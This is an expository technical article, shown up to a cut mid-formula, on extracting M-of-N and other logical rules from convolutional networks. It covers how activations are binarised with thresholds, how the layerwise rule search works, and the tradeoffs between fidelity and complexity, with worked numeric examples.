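# Extracting symbolic rules from the layers of convolutional networks

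## What it means to extract rules from a convolutional network

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network, or part of one, into logical rules that a person can read. Each rule is an if-then statement, such as "if filter 54 is active and filter 12 is not, then the image shows a bedroom". The network itself contains weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted until most of the network's outputs are correct, and it produces thousands more numbers, called activations, for every image it processes. Rule extraction converts activations into statements that are either true or false, then searches for rules that use the statements about one layer to predict those about a later layer or the network's output. The rules should be short enough to understand and close to what the network does, but these aims conflict because a complete description may be as long as the network itself.

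### What the network computes

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels high and 32 pixels wide is a 32 × 32 × 3 block, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A convolutional layer slides small sets of learned weights, called filters or kernels, across this block. *Lecture 5* of a Stanford course on computer vision (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with 5 × 5 × 3 filters. At each position, a filter multiplies its 75 weights by the 75 numbers beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias, to produce one number. The filter fits at 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a 28 × 28 grid, called a feature map. Six filters produce six feature maps. The filters of the next layer extend through all six maps, and ten filters of size 5 × 5 × 6 produce ten 24 × 24 maps.

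Each number then passes through an activation function. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain in *Convolutional neural networks* that the most common one today is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A filter therefore has a high activation where the image resembles the pattern in its weights, and often has zero activation elsewhere. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect its pattern anywhere in the image.

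Pooling layers make the maps smaller. Max pooling usually keeps the largest number in each 2 × 2 patch and discards the other three, which halves the height and the width. Global average pooling replaces an entire feature map with its mean. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, the network strings the remaining numbers into one list and passes them to one or more dense layers, also known as fully connected layers. A neuron is a unit that computes a single activation, and each neuron in a dense layer takes a weighted sum of every number in the list. The last dense layer has one neuron per class. The softmax function turns the outputs z of these neurons into probabilities that sum to 1, by the formula

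p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the network's prediction is the class k with the highest probability.

Filters in the first layer often respond to edges at a particular angle or to contrasts between opposing colours, while deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Li and colleagues say convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, an architecture that first succeeded with text, have led since 2021.

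### The vocabulary of rules

A literal is a statement about a neuron or filter that is true or false, such as "filter 54 is active", or the negation of such a statement, such as "filter 54 is not active". Since activations are continuous, a literal needs a threshold. For example, X may stand for "the activation x is greater than a", where a is a chosen number. Converting a continuous activation into true or false in this way is called binarisation. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". A conjunction joins literals with "and" and is true only when all of them are true. A disjunction joins literals with "or" and is true when at least one of them is true.

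A rule has a head, which is its conclusion, and a body, which holds its conditions. Logicians write the head first, so H ← X1 ∧ ¬X2 means that H holds if X1 is true and X2 is false. A body in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a disjunction of conjunctions, meaning a list of alternative sets of conditions. DNF can express any true-or-false function of its literals, because it can list every combination that makes the function true. But twenty literals have over a million combinations of truth values, and a rule that lists a large share of them is a lookup table, with no explanatory value.

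A decision tree represents rules as a series of tests. Each internal node tests a condition, the result determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end gives a class. Each path from the root to a leaf is a conjunction of test results, and the disjunction of all paths that end in the same class is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) for that class.

Much of the work on neural networks uses M-of-N rules, whose conclusion holds when at least M of their N listed literals are true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, give this example:

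H ← 2-of-{X1, X2, ¬X3}

It is equivalent to three conjunctions, any one of which is enough for H:

H ← (X1 ∧ X2) ∨ (X1 ∧ ¬X3) ∨ (X2 ∧ ¬X3)

An M-of-N rule gives H when at least M of its N literals are true. For example, a rule might require at least two of X1, X2 and ¬X3. If X1 is true and X2 and X3 are false, then X1 and ¬X3 hold, so the rule gives H. If X3 becomes true, only X1 still holds and the rule no longer gives H. An M-of-N rule is a conjunction when M equals N and a disjunction when M is 1.

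An M-of-N rule is much shorter than the equivalent list of conjunctions, which needs one conjunction for every way to choose M literals from N. A 5-of-10 rule, for example, replaces 252 conjunctions of five literals each. The rule also works roughly like a neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. The resemblance is only approximate because the rule gives every listed input a weight of the same size, while a real neuron's weights differ.

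### Kinds of extraction and measures of success

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the classification that most later surveys have followed. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists the classification's five dimensions as the form of the rules, how far the method looks inside the network, whether it requires a particular architecture or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and the amount of computation required. The second dimension, which Andrews and his co-authors named translucency, has had the most influence and divides methods into pedagogical, decompositional and eclectic.

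Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a black box and describes its output in terms of its input. One example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in the 1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It submits inputs to the network, records the predicted classes and grows a decision tree to reproduce them, with M-of-N conditions at the nodes. Ordinary tree learning runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN avoids this because the network can label as many invented inputs as the algorithm needs. On a heart-disease data set, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the TREPAN tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a tree learned directly from the data by the standard algorithm C4.5. That data set had 13 named medical features, but an image classifier takes pixels as input, and a rule about the brightness of one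 pixel means little when the object may appear anywhere in the picture.

Decompositional extraction finds rules for each hidden or output unit in terms of the units that feed into it, and may then combine these rules into longer ones that run from input to output. In a convolutional network, the rules can use literals about filters, which respond to features such as edges or eyes, instead of literals about pixels. Eclectic extraction also examines the internal units, but its rules link inputs directly to outputs.

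Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole network's behaviour, and a local explanation covers its decision on one input. A set of rules can provide both, because the full set describes the network and the rules whose bodies are true for a particular image explain the prediction for that image.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a network or a set of rules gives the correct label. A faithful copy of a network repeats most of its mistakes, so fidelity can be higher than accuracy. The TREPAN tree for heart disease, for example, had a fidelity of 94.1% and an accuracy of 81.8%. Rules with high accuracy and low fidelity may be a good classifier, but they do not explain the network. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez use "accuracy"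 for agreement with the network. Even high fidelity shows only that the answers mostly match, not that the rules and the network reach them in the same way.

Readability is harder to measure, so most researchers count. Rule-set size, the total number of conditions in all the rules, is the usual stand-in.

### Early rules and the case against them

Stephen Gallant published the first extraction method in 1988, for what he called connectionist expert systems. Other early methods searched for subsets of a unit's incoming links whose combined weight was enough to activate the unit, and wrote each subset as a conjunction. The number of subsets doubles with every additional link, so the search was feasible only for small networks or with a cap on rule length.

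Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that many of these conjunctions were fragments of a single M-of-N rule. Their algorithm groups the links into each unit by similar weight and gives every link in a group the group's average. It then removes groups that cannot affect whether the unit is active, or that never do so on the training examples, and retrains the biases to compensate. Finally, it writes each unit as a rule and simplifies it where it can. In one worked example, a unit has three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. The four lighter links can add at most 4.4, which never changes whether the unit is active, so the algorithm drops them. Two of the heavier links are enough to activate the unit but one is not, which gives a 2-of-3 rule.

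Towell and Shavlik built small and unusual networks out of existing rules from molecular biology, trained them on examples and then extracted the corrected rules. One task, with 106 examples, was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The other was to find the boundaries where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence. The extracted rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples in the promoter task and on 93% in the boundary task. On new examples they were about as accurate as the networks or slightly better. For the promoters, an algorithm of the older subset type produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions and was less accurate.

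These results depended on Towell and Shavlik's two assumptions, that every unit is either almost fully active or almost inactive and that training does not change what a unit stands for. Because of the second assumption, a unit that began as "contact" in the biologists' rules could keep that name after training. Neither assumption can be taken for granted in an ordinary convolutional network, whose ReLU activations have no upper limit and whose filters start out as random numbers. The rules also agreed with the network much less often on training examples it got wrong, matching it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for boundaries. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which proposes networks that can be read exactly as logical formulas, describes the fidelity gap in methods of this kind as irreducible.

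Soon after, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* raised a more basic difficulty. In a distributed representation, an idea corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and a single unit usually has no clear logical meaning. Thrun therefore gave up rules about single units and proved rules about the network's overall input and output, by working out which ranges of activation are compatible with one another. The rules were exact, but for a small network that modelled a robot arm, the first ten covered 30.2% of the possible arm positions, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact, accurate rules exist for every network.

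Research on rule extraction declined after the 1990s and picked up again when deep networks made interpretability pressing. By then the objection had become stronger. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) point out that one can see what activates a unit in the first hidden layer, near the input, and what effect activating a unit has in the last hidden layer, near the output. For the layers in between, neither is easy. A unit's effect depends on the activations of all the other units in its layer, so its role in isolation is not well defined. Deep networks also rely on very many weak statistical regularities, some of them accidents of the training data, and nothing in the network shows which are real. Frosst and Hinton conclude that "it seems wise to abandon the idea" of explaining a network's decisions through its individual hidden units.

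In one pedagogical approach, researchers trained a decision tree to imitate a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A tree trained on the true labels alone reached at most 94.45%, and one also trained on the network's predictions reached 96.76%. The tree is easier to follow than the network, but it works completely differently and doesn't explain the network's layers.

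Depth adds to the problem, because rules that explain each layer through an earlier one form a hierarchy that soon becomes too large to read unless every rule is very simple. A recent version of the objection concerns superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the resulting neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each responds to a mixture of seemingly unrelated things.

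The objection combines two claims. One is that single neurons do not correspond to ideas a person would recognise, which makes their symbols hard to name. The other is that no short rule predicts one neuron from others, which makes the rules too long. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a neuron that reliably detects beds might still need a very long rule. Frosst and Hinton gave reasons for the objection but did not measure the length of any rules about hidden units. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, treats the second claim as central. He argues that neural and logical systems do not compute in inherently different ways and that the main difference between them is complexity. This complexity can be measured for each layer, and it varies a good deal between layers.

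### The choices in any extraction

Extracting rules from a convolutional network requires choosing which layer to describe and what to describe it in terms of. Rules between neighbouring layers stay close to the actual computation, but explaining an output through the early filters then takes a chain of rules. Rules that link a late layer directly to the output need no chain, but they leave everything before that layer unexplained.

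The researcher must next decide what counts as a literal. A neuron in a dense layer has one activation per image, so a threshold is enough to turn it into a literal. A filter with a 28 × 28 feature map has 784 activations, so the researcher must either choose one position or reduce the whole map to a single number before applying a threshold. A badly placed threshold can make a literal true for nearly every image.

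Choosing a form for the rules involves a tradeoff between length and clarity. Towell and Shavlik found that a single conjunction is often easier to understand than a single M-of-N rule, but a complete set of M-of-N rules is usually easier to understand because it is much smaller. Decision trees put the conditions in order, which helps a reader trace one prediction.

Each symbol then needs a name that describes what its filter detects, such as "bed" instead of "filter 54". To choose the name, someone has to look at the images that activate the filter or compare its feature map with labelled objects.

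The last step is to test the rules, usually by measuring their fidelity on images not used in the search and counting their conditions. A proof that a rule holds for every possible input would be stronger evidence, but Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, showed that checking this is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. For networks of practical size, the evidence for a rule therefore comes mostly from samples and depends on which images they include.

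## Turning activations into true-or-false statements

Binarisation produces the literals that make up every extracted rule, so the choice of what each literal refers to, and of its threshold, limits which images the rules can tell apart. If two images make exactly the same literals true, any rule built from those literals gives the same output for both, even if the network's outputs differ.

### Neurons, filters and groups of filters

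The smallest unit a literal can refer to is a single neuron, which in a convolutional layer means one position in one feature map. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use single neurons in a network that classifies Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network's first hidden layer has 784 neurons per feature map, and they explain only the one whose best threshold gives the most information about the network's output. In their worked example this is neuron 96, which covers a 5 × 5 patch of the image centred at position (3, 12). A literal about neuron 96 therefore specifies an exact position but ignores the other 783 where the same filter might have found its pattern. This matters less for Fashion-MNIST, where the clothing is centred, than for photographs, where an object can appear anywhere.

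Giving each neuron its own literal also produces a very large number of literals. The last convolutional layer of VGG16, a standard network, has 512 filters. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each filter produces a 14 × 14 map, so the layer contains 100,352 neurons. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi) gives each filter one literal instead, which reduces the number to 512. It cites earlier work by Bologna and Fossati, who used individual neurons as conditions and found the rules for the convolutional layers so complex that they used them only for explanation, not prediction.

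To give a whole filter one truth value, ERIC first reduces its feature map A to a single number, the norm. Two norms are in common use:

L1 norm: ‖A‖₁ = Σ |A_uv|

L2 norm: ‖A‖₂ = √(Σ A_uv²)

Both sums run over all positions (u, v) in the map, so moving the activations changes neither norm. A filter that responds to a bed has the same norm whether the bed is on the left or the right. In a map with four positions, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) both have an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 4. The activations (1, 1, 1, 1) also have an L1 norm of 4, but their L2 norm is 2, because squaring gives more weight to strong activations. Townsend and colleagues chose L1 because it gave higher fidelity in preliminary experiments. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024), a later system modelled partly on ERIC, uses L2.

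How much the loss of position matters depends on what the network does next. If global average pooling follows, the dense layer receives only the mean of each map. ReLU activations are never negative, so the L1 norm equals this mean multiplied by the number of positions, and it discards nothing that the network uses later. The standard VGG16 has no global average pooling. Its first dense layer has a separate weight for every position in every map, so a filter's response can count towards a class at the top of an image and against it at the bottom, a difference that a norm removes.

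ERIC computes the norm after max pooling wherever a pooling layer directly follows the convolution. When Townsend and colleagues extracted rules from different layers of VGG16, accuracy and fidelity generally rose towards the output, with an extra peak at the tenth convolutional layer. Pooling follows both the tenth and thirteenth layers, and Townsend and colleagues suggest that pooling before binarisation may help.

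One filter per literal still assumes that each filter works alone, although several filters in a layer often respond to the same object. Padalkar and Gupta (2023), in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, present a version of NeSyFOLD, called NeSyFOLD-G, whose literals refer to groups of similar filters. It measures the similarity of two feature maps A and B by their cosine similarity:

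cos(A, B) = Σ A_uv B_uv / (‖A‖₂ ‖B‖₂)

For ReLU activations this is a number between 0 and 1. It is high when both filters respond in the same places, regardless of how strongly. The maps (0, 3, 0, 4) and (0, 6, 0, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (0, 3, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 4, 0) have a similarity of 0 despite their equal norms. The grouping proceeds as follows:

1. For a given filter, find the ten training images on which its feature map has the largest norm.
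2. On each of these images, compute the cosine similarity between this filter's map and the map of every other filter in the layer.
3. Average the ten similarities for each of the other filters, and put every filter with an average above 0.8 into the group.
4. Repeat for every filter, which gives as many groups as there are filters.
5. For each image, average the norms of the filters in a group, and binarise this average.

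Groups can overlap, and filter A's group can include filter B even if B's group doesn't include A, because each group depends on the ten images that most strongly activate one particular filter. The procedure uses position to decide which filters belong together, then discards it in the last step by averaging norms. The average also can't be used to tell whether one member responded strongly or all of them responded moderately.

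In exchange, the rules become shorter. On the task of distinguishing bathrooms from bedrooms in Places, a large collection of scene photographs, grouping reduced the average rule set from 28 conditions to 11, with fidelity unchanged at 0.93. For five kinds of room, the rules shrank from 131 conditions to 83 and fidelity rose from 0.67 to 0.68. For handwritten digits, they shrank from 271 to 216 and fidelity fell from 0.91 to 0.90. These counts treat a group as one condition however many filters it contains, so some of the complexity has moved from the rules into the literals.

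### Choosing the threshold

ERIC's threshold for a filter is its average norm over the n training images:

θ = (1/n) Σ_i ‖A_i‖₁

The filter counts as active on an image if its norm is greater than θ. This rule requires no labels or tuning, but it doesn't account for how widely the norms vary.

NeSyFOLD adds the spread. If m is the mean of a filter's L2 norms over the training images and s is their standard deviation, the threshold is

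θ = αm + γs, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.7.

Users can change the two weights, but Padalkar and colleagues used the same values for all their data sets. With these values, the threshold lies below the mean when s is less than four sevenths of m, and above it otherwise. The threshold is therefore below the mean for a filter that gives similar norms for most images, and above it for one whose norms are near zero for most images and large for a few. Sawant and Krejčí use NeSyFOLD as their example of rule extraction from convolutional networks.

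Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose thresholds by information gain, a measure long used to build decision trees. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty about a label. If a share p_k of the images belongs to class k, the entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

This is 0 when all images have the same label and 1 bit when two labels are equally common. A threshold a splits the images into those with x > a and those with x ≤ a. The information gain is the original entropy minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by their sizes:

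gain(a) = H − (n_high / n) H_high − (n_low / n) H_low

The method tries the possible thresholds for a neuron and keeps the one with the largest gain. It first does this for the neuron that a rule is to explain, using the classes that the network predicts as labels. It then does the same for each neuron that feeds into the first, using the truth values of the first neuron's literal as labels. An input neuron can therefore have different thresholds in rules for different targets, so two literals about it may not mean the same thing.

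A single position in an early layer reveals little about the class by itself, so even the best threshold may give only a small gain. For neuron 96, the most informative in its feature map, the best threshold was 0.0004, which does little more than separate positive activations from the rest, and the gain was 0.015. Ten equally common classes have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the neuron removed less than 1% of the uncertainty about the network's answer.

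*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure that also depends on labels. The purity of a threshold t for a class is the share of images in the class with an activation of at least t, plus the share of all other images with an activation below t. A perfect threshold scores 2 and a useless one scores 1. Because each share is calculated separately, a rare class counts as much as the rest of the data put together. For each class, the method keeps the few neurons with the highest purity. Geng and colleagues describe even these neurons as soft switches that sometimes turn on for the wrong class.

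### A worked example

Suppose one filter has norms of 2, 4, 4, 6, 10 and 10 on six training images, and the network classifies three of them as kitchens and three as bedrooms. ERIC and NeSyFOLD use different norms, but this example applies both formulas to the same six numbers so that the thresholds can be compared.

The mean is 36 / 6 = 6. The squared differences from the mean are 16, 4, 4, 0, 16 and 16, which add up to 56, so the standard deviation is √(56 / 6) ≈ 3.06. The NeSyFOLD threshold is 0.6 × 6 + 0.7 × 3.06 ≈ 5.74.

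| Image | Norm | Network's answer | Active by the mean (6) | Active by NeSyFOLD (5.74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | kitchen | no | no |
| B | 4 | kitchen | no | no |
| C | 4 | bedroom | no | no |
| D | 6 | kitchen | no | yes |
| E | 10 | bedroom | yes | yes |
| F | 10 | bedroom | yes | yes |

Two images are active under the mean threshold and three under the NeSyFOLD formula. The difference is image D, which is inactive under the mean threshold because its norm equals the mean and is not strictly greater than it.

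The starting entropy for information gain is 1 bit because the classes are equally common. A threshold between 6 and 10, such as 8, puts E and F in the upper part, which has an entropy of 0 because both are bedrooms. The lower part has three kitchens and one bedroom, with an entropy of 0.811, so the gain is 1 − (4/6) × 0.811 ≈ 0.459. A threshold between 4 and 6 puts D, E and F in the upper part. Each part then has two images of one class and one of the other, with an entropy of 0.918, so the gain is only 0.082. A threshold between 2 and 4, the remaining option, gives a gain of 0.191. The gain is therefore highest for a threshold between 6 and 10, which marks the same images as the mean does. Choosing by purity for the bedroom class gives the same split, which scores 1.67 against 1.33 for the one between 4 and 6.

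If the network had classified D as a bedroom, the best threshold would lie between 4 and 6, with a gain of 0.459, and would mark the same images as the NeSyFOLD formula. The two thresholds calculated from the norms would stay the same, because the norms would not change. A formula based on norms alone can produce a useful threshold, but it does not optimize for one.

### What binarisation loses

Later layers use the size of an activation as well as its presence. Consider a neuron that adds the norms of two filters and is active when the sum exceeds 16. Suppose each filter's literal is true when its norm exceeds 6, and that the norms are 7 and 7 for one image and 10 and 10 for another. Both literals are true for both images, but the sums are 14 and 20, so the neuron is active only for the second. No rule that uses only these literals can be right about both images, which limits fidelity however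 the rules are found. With hundreds of literals, few images make exactly the same ones true, so the maximum fidelity is high. A readable rule set uses far fewer literals, so many more images become indistinguishable, which can lower that maximum.

Discarding the size of activations may reduce accuracy less than discarding their position. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) reports an experiment that replaced every positive filter response with 1 and every other response with 0, while keeping all positions. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, performed almost as well on the binary responses as on the originals, both in classifying images and in locating objects. The network in *Grid Cell Path Integration For Movement-Based Visual Object Recognition* (2021) produces 128 binary features at each of 25 image locations,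 and a linear classifier using all of them was more than 99% accurate. However, both classifiers could combine thousands of binary inputs, which is too many for a short rule. Keeping position in the second network produces 3,200 literals of the form "feature 40 is active at location 7".

NeSyFOLD's fidelity falls as classes are added, from 0.93 for two kinds of room to 0.85 for three and 0.67 for five. Padalkar and Gupta attribute this to binarisation, arguing that more classes require more filters and that binarising each filter loses information. But the number of classes cannot be the only cause, because fidelity was 0.75 on a set of 43 traffic signs. The signs were easier for the network to classify, with an accuracy of 98% compared with 70% for ten kinds of room. Where filters separate the classes only weakly, a single threshold on their norms probably removes much of the remaining difference.

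On ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD produced no rules in two of five runs because the learning algorithm found no binarised filter informative enough to use. When filters were grouped, one run in five failed. Average fidelity was 0.23 without grouping and 0.33 with it. The reported spreads are consistent with averages that count a failed run as zero. If so, the successful runs averaged about 0.38 and 0.41, and most of the gain came from failing less often. *NeSyFOLD*, a 2023 workshop paper by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, reports that ERIC had a fidelity of 0.39 on the same classes and varied little between runs. The failures therefore depend on the threshold formula and the rule-learning algorithm as well as on binarisation.

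One remedy is to use several thresholds per unit. *Supervised Hebbian learning in Deep Counterstream Associative Networks* (2026) applies this to pixel values, turning on more binary cells as a pixel gets brighter. For the six norms above, the literals "norm > 3" and "norm > 8" would separate low, middle and high responses, but would double the number of literals. It may be useful to give the middle range its own literal, since a filter can respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco criticise explanations that consider only a neuron's highest activations. They divide its activations into clusters and explain each range separately. Other researchers change the network instead, either training it so that its activations are nearly binary or building a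 binary network from the start.

### Spotting a bad threshold

The simplest check is to count how often each literal is true. A literal that is true for half the images can carry up to 1 bit of information, but one true for 99% of them can carry at most 0.08 bits. *Grid Cell Path Integration For Movement-Based Visual Object Recognition* reports that its binary features worked best when they had high entropy, so that each contributed to a reasonable share of the examples.

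The NeSyFOLD formula can produce literals that are always true. Suppose a filter has norms of 9, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 11 on six images. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation 0.58, so the threshold is about 6.4 and the filter counts as active on every image. With the mean as the threshold, it would count as active only on the last image. If the differences between the norms are noise, neither result is very useful, and it may be best to drop the filter.

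A literal can be useful even if it is rarely true. Among 43 equally common traffic signs, a filter that detects one sign perfectly is active on only 2.3% of the images. The writer of the rules should therefore also count how often the literal is true within each class. The threshold works well if the literal is true for nearly all images of one sign and almost no others. A literal that is equally rare in every class does not help identify the class by itself.

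Literals that are almost always true or almost always false cause a different problem in the head of a rule. If a neuron counts as active on 99% of images, a rule that always predicts "active" agrees with the network 99% of the time without using any inputs. A high score for a rule that predicts this neuron therefore means little unless it is clearly above 99%.

It also helps to move the threshold slightly and count how many truth values change. In the worked example, lowering the mean threshold from 6 to 5.9 makes the literal true for image D. If many images lie this close to the threshold, small differences in the training set can change the literal and therefore the rules. The threshold should stay fixed when the rules are applied to new images, as it does in NeSyFOLD. If a literal is true for 40% of the training images but only 5% of comparable new ones, the threshold reflects the training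 set more than the filter.

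## Extracting M-of-N rules one layer at a time

Once neurons have literals, the next step is to predict each neuron's literal from those of the neurons that feed into it. In 2020, Odense and d'Avila Garcez published a method that finds one M-of-N rule per neuron and lets the user choose how much fidelity to give up for a shorter rule. They applied it to every layer of several small convolutional networks to measure how long the rules need to be, which Frosst and Hinton had not done.

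### The search

For a target neuron h with n input neurons, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold for h by information gain, which gives the literal H.
2. Choose a threshold for each input neuron, which gives the literals X1 to Xn. If an input has a negative weight, use the negated literal, because a high activation in that input makes h less likely to be active.
3. Sort the literals by the size of their weights, ignoring signs, with the largest first.
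4. For every N from 1 to n, take the first N literals. For every M from 1 to N, form the M-of-N rule for H from these literals.
5. Add two trivial rules, one that always predicts "active" and one that always predicts "inactive".
6. Score every rule on a sample of images and keep the best.

Sorting the literals makes the search feasible. A neuron with 25 inputs has more than 33 million possible sets of inputs, and combining each set with every possible M gives about 419 million M-of-N rules. Sorting leaves only 25 sets, because a rule that includes the tenth literal must also include the nine before it. These sets give 325 rules, plus the two trivial ones. In general, n inputs give n(n + 1)/2 rules, so the work grows with n² instead of 2ⁿ. Even 1,024 inputs give only about 525,000 rules. Each rule's score is independent of the others, so a cluster of computers can score them in parallel.

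Odense proves in his thesis that sorting loses no accuracy in the idealised case where every input is 0 or 1 and all combinations of inputs are equally common. In that case, the most accurate rule with N literals uses the N largest weights. Suppose two rules have the same M and differ in only one literal. Rule A contains Xa, and rule B contains Xb, which has a smaller weight. The rules disagree only when exactly M − 1 of their shared literals are true and exactly one of Xa and Xb is true. These inputs come in pairs that differ only in which of the two literals is true, and the neuron's total input is larger when Xa is true. If the neuron is active for both inputs in a pair, or for neither, each rule makes one mistake. If it is active for only one, that must be the input where Xa is true, so rule A is right on both inputs and rule B is wrong on both. Rule A therefore never makes more mistakes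 than rule B.

The proof fails when inputs are correlated, because one member of a pair may then be much more common than the other. Suppose X1 and X2 both have weight 3 but exactly one of them is true in every image, perhaps because they detect the same edge in two neighbouring places. X3 has weight 2, and the neuron is active when the total exceeds 4. X1 and X2 together always contribute 3, so the neuron is active exactly when X3 is true. The ideal rule is 1-of-{X3}, but the search never tries it because X3 comes third in the order. It can only find the equivalent rule 2-of-{X1, X2, X3}, which has six conditions when written out as conjunctions. Correlation is normal in images because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a short rule may exist even when this search finds only a long one.

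### Error, complexity and the balance between them

The error of a rule R is the share of sample inputs on which it disagrees with the network:

E(R) = (1/|I|) Σ |R(x) − N(x)|

Here I is the set of sample inputs, and R(x) and N(x) are the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) that the rule and the network, respectively, give H for input x. The rule's fidelity for this one neuron is therefore 1 − E.

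Complexity starts from the length of the rule in disjunctive normal form. For an M-of-N rule this is M × binom(N, M), where binom(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M literals from N. A 3-of-4 rule has four conjunctions of three literals each, or 12 conditions. The method takes the logarithm of this length and divides it by the largest value possible for a neuron with n inputs:

C(R) = log(M × binom(N, M)) / log(m × binom(n, m)), with m = (n + 1)/2, rounded up

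C is 0 for a rule with one literal and 1 for the longest possible rule. The trivial rules also count as 0.

This measure does not reflect the brevity of the M-of-N form. A 5-of-13 rule lists 13 literals but counts as 6,435 conditions. However, the measure gives a rule and its negation the same count. For example, the negation of "at least 3 of 4 literals are true" is "at least 2 of the 4 literals are false", and both count as 12 conditions.

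Dividing by a maximum makes layers hard to compare. A complexity of 0.1 corresponds to about 2 conditions with 9 inputs, but about 8,300 with 128 inputs.

The method keeps the rule with the lowest loss,

L(R) = E(R) + βC(R)

where β is the price of complexity. At β = 0 only the error counts, and a large enough β always selects a rule with zero complexity.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the measures with a neuron that has two binary inputs, weights of 1 and −0.5, and a bias of 1. The rule 1-of-{X1, ¬X2} is wrong for one of the four input combinations, so its error is 0.25, and its complexity is 1. But the neuron's total is positive for all four combinations, so the trivial rule "always active" has zero error and zero complexity and is the best choice at every β.

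### A worked example from a clothing classifier

Neuron 96 of the Fashion-MNIST network, whose threshold appeared in the discussion of binarisation, has 25 inputs because it covers a 5 × 5 patch of a greyscale image. The longest possible rule for 25 inputs is 13-of-25, which has 67,603,900 conditions, a number whose natural logarithm is 18.03. As Odense and d'Avila Garcez increased the penalty on complexity, the search selected three rules in turn. The 5-of-13 rule has 6,435 conditions, and the logarithm of that number is 8.77, so the rule's complexity is 8.77 / 18.03 ≈ 0.49. The complexity of the 3-of-4 rule is 2.48 / 18.03 ≈ 0.14.

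| Rule | Conditions when written out | Complexity C | Error E | Preferred when β is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 | below 0.05 |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 | between 0.05 and 0.63 |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | above 0.63 |

Two rules have equal losses when β equals the difference in their errors divided by the difference in their complexities. This is (0.043 − 0.025) / (0.486 − 0.138) ≈ 0.05 for the two longer rules and (0.13 − 0.043) / 0.138 ≈ 0.63 for the two shorter ones. The 3-of-4 rule has the lowest loss over the wide range between these values because it has nine fewer literals than the 5-of-13 rule and its error is only 1.8 percentage points higher.

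The paper prints these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they are probably fractions. For the final layer of an MNIST network, its text gives an average error of "0.013%", while a table lists an accuracy of 98.7%, which is an error of 0.013 as a fraction. If the percent signs were correct, the preferred rule for neuron 96 would change near β = 0.0005 and β = 0.006, far below the values of 0.1 to 1 that the paper uses elsewhere. Odense's thesis supports this reading because it equates an error of 0.061 with an accuracy of 93.9% in an example for a different neuron, although it repeats the "0.013%" for the final layer.

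The neuron in the thesis, number 335, is harder to describe. A 3-of-6 rule has an error of 0.061, a 2-of-4 rule 0.077 and a 2-of-3 rule 0.100, but a single literal is wrong on 33% of the samples. To apply the 3-of-6 rule to an image, one compares each of the six pixels with its threshold and counts the true literals. In Odense's example four are true, so the rule predicts that the neuron is active. This is correct, since the neuron's activation of 0.474 is above its threshold of 0.134.

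### Comparison with provably optimal rules

The search considers only M-of-N rules that follow the order of the weights. To estimate how much these restrictions worsen the results, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared the search with CORELS, an algorithm that proves its answers optimal. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS as an interpretable alternative to black-box models, for example in predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years.

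CORELS produces a rule list, a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. The first rule whose conditions hold gives the answer, and a default answer covers every case that no rule catches. The algorithm minimises

R = ℓ + λK

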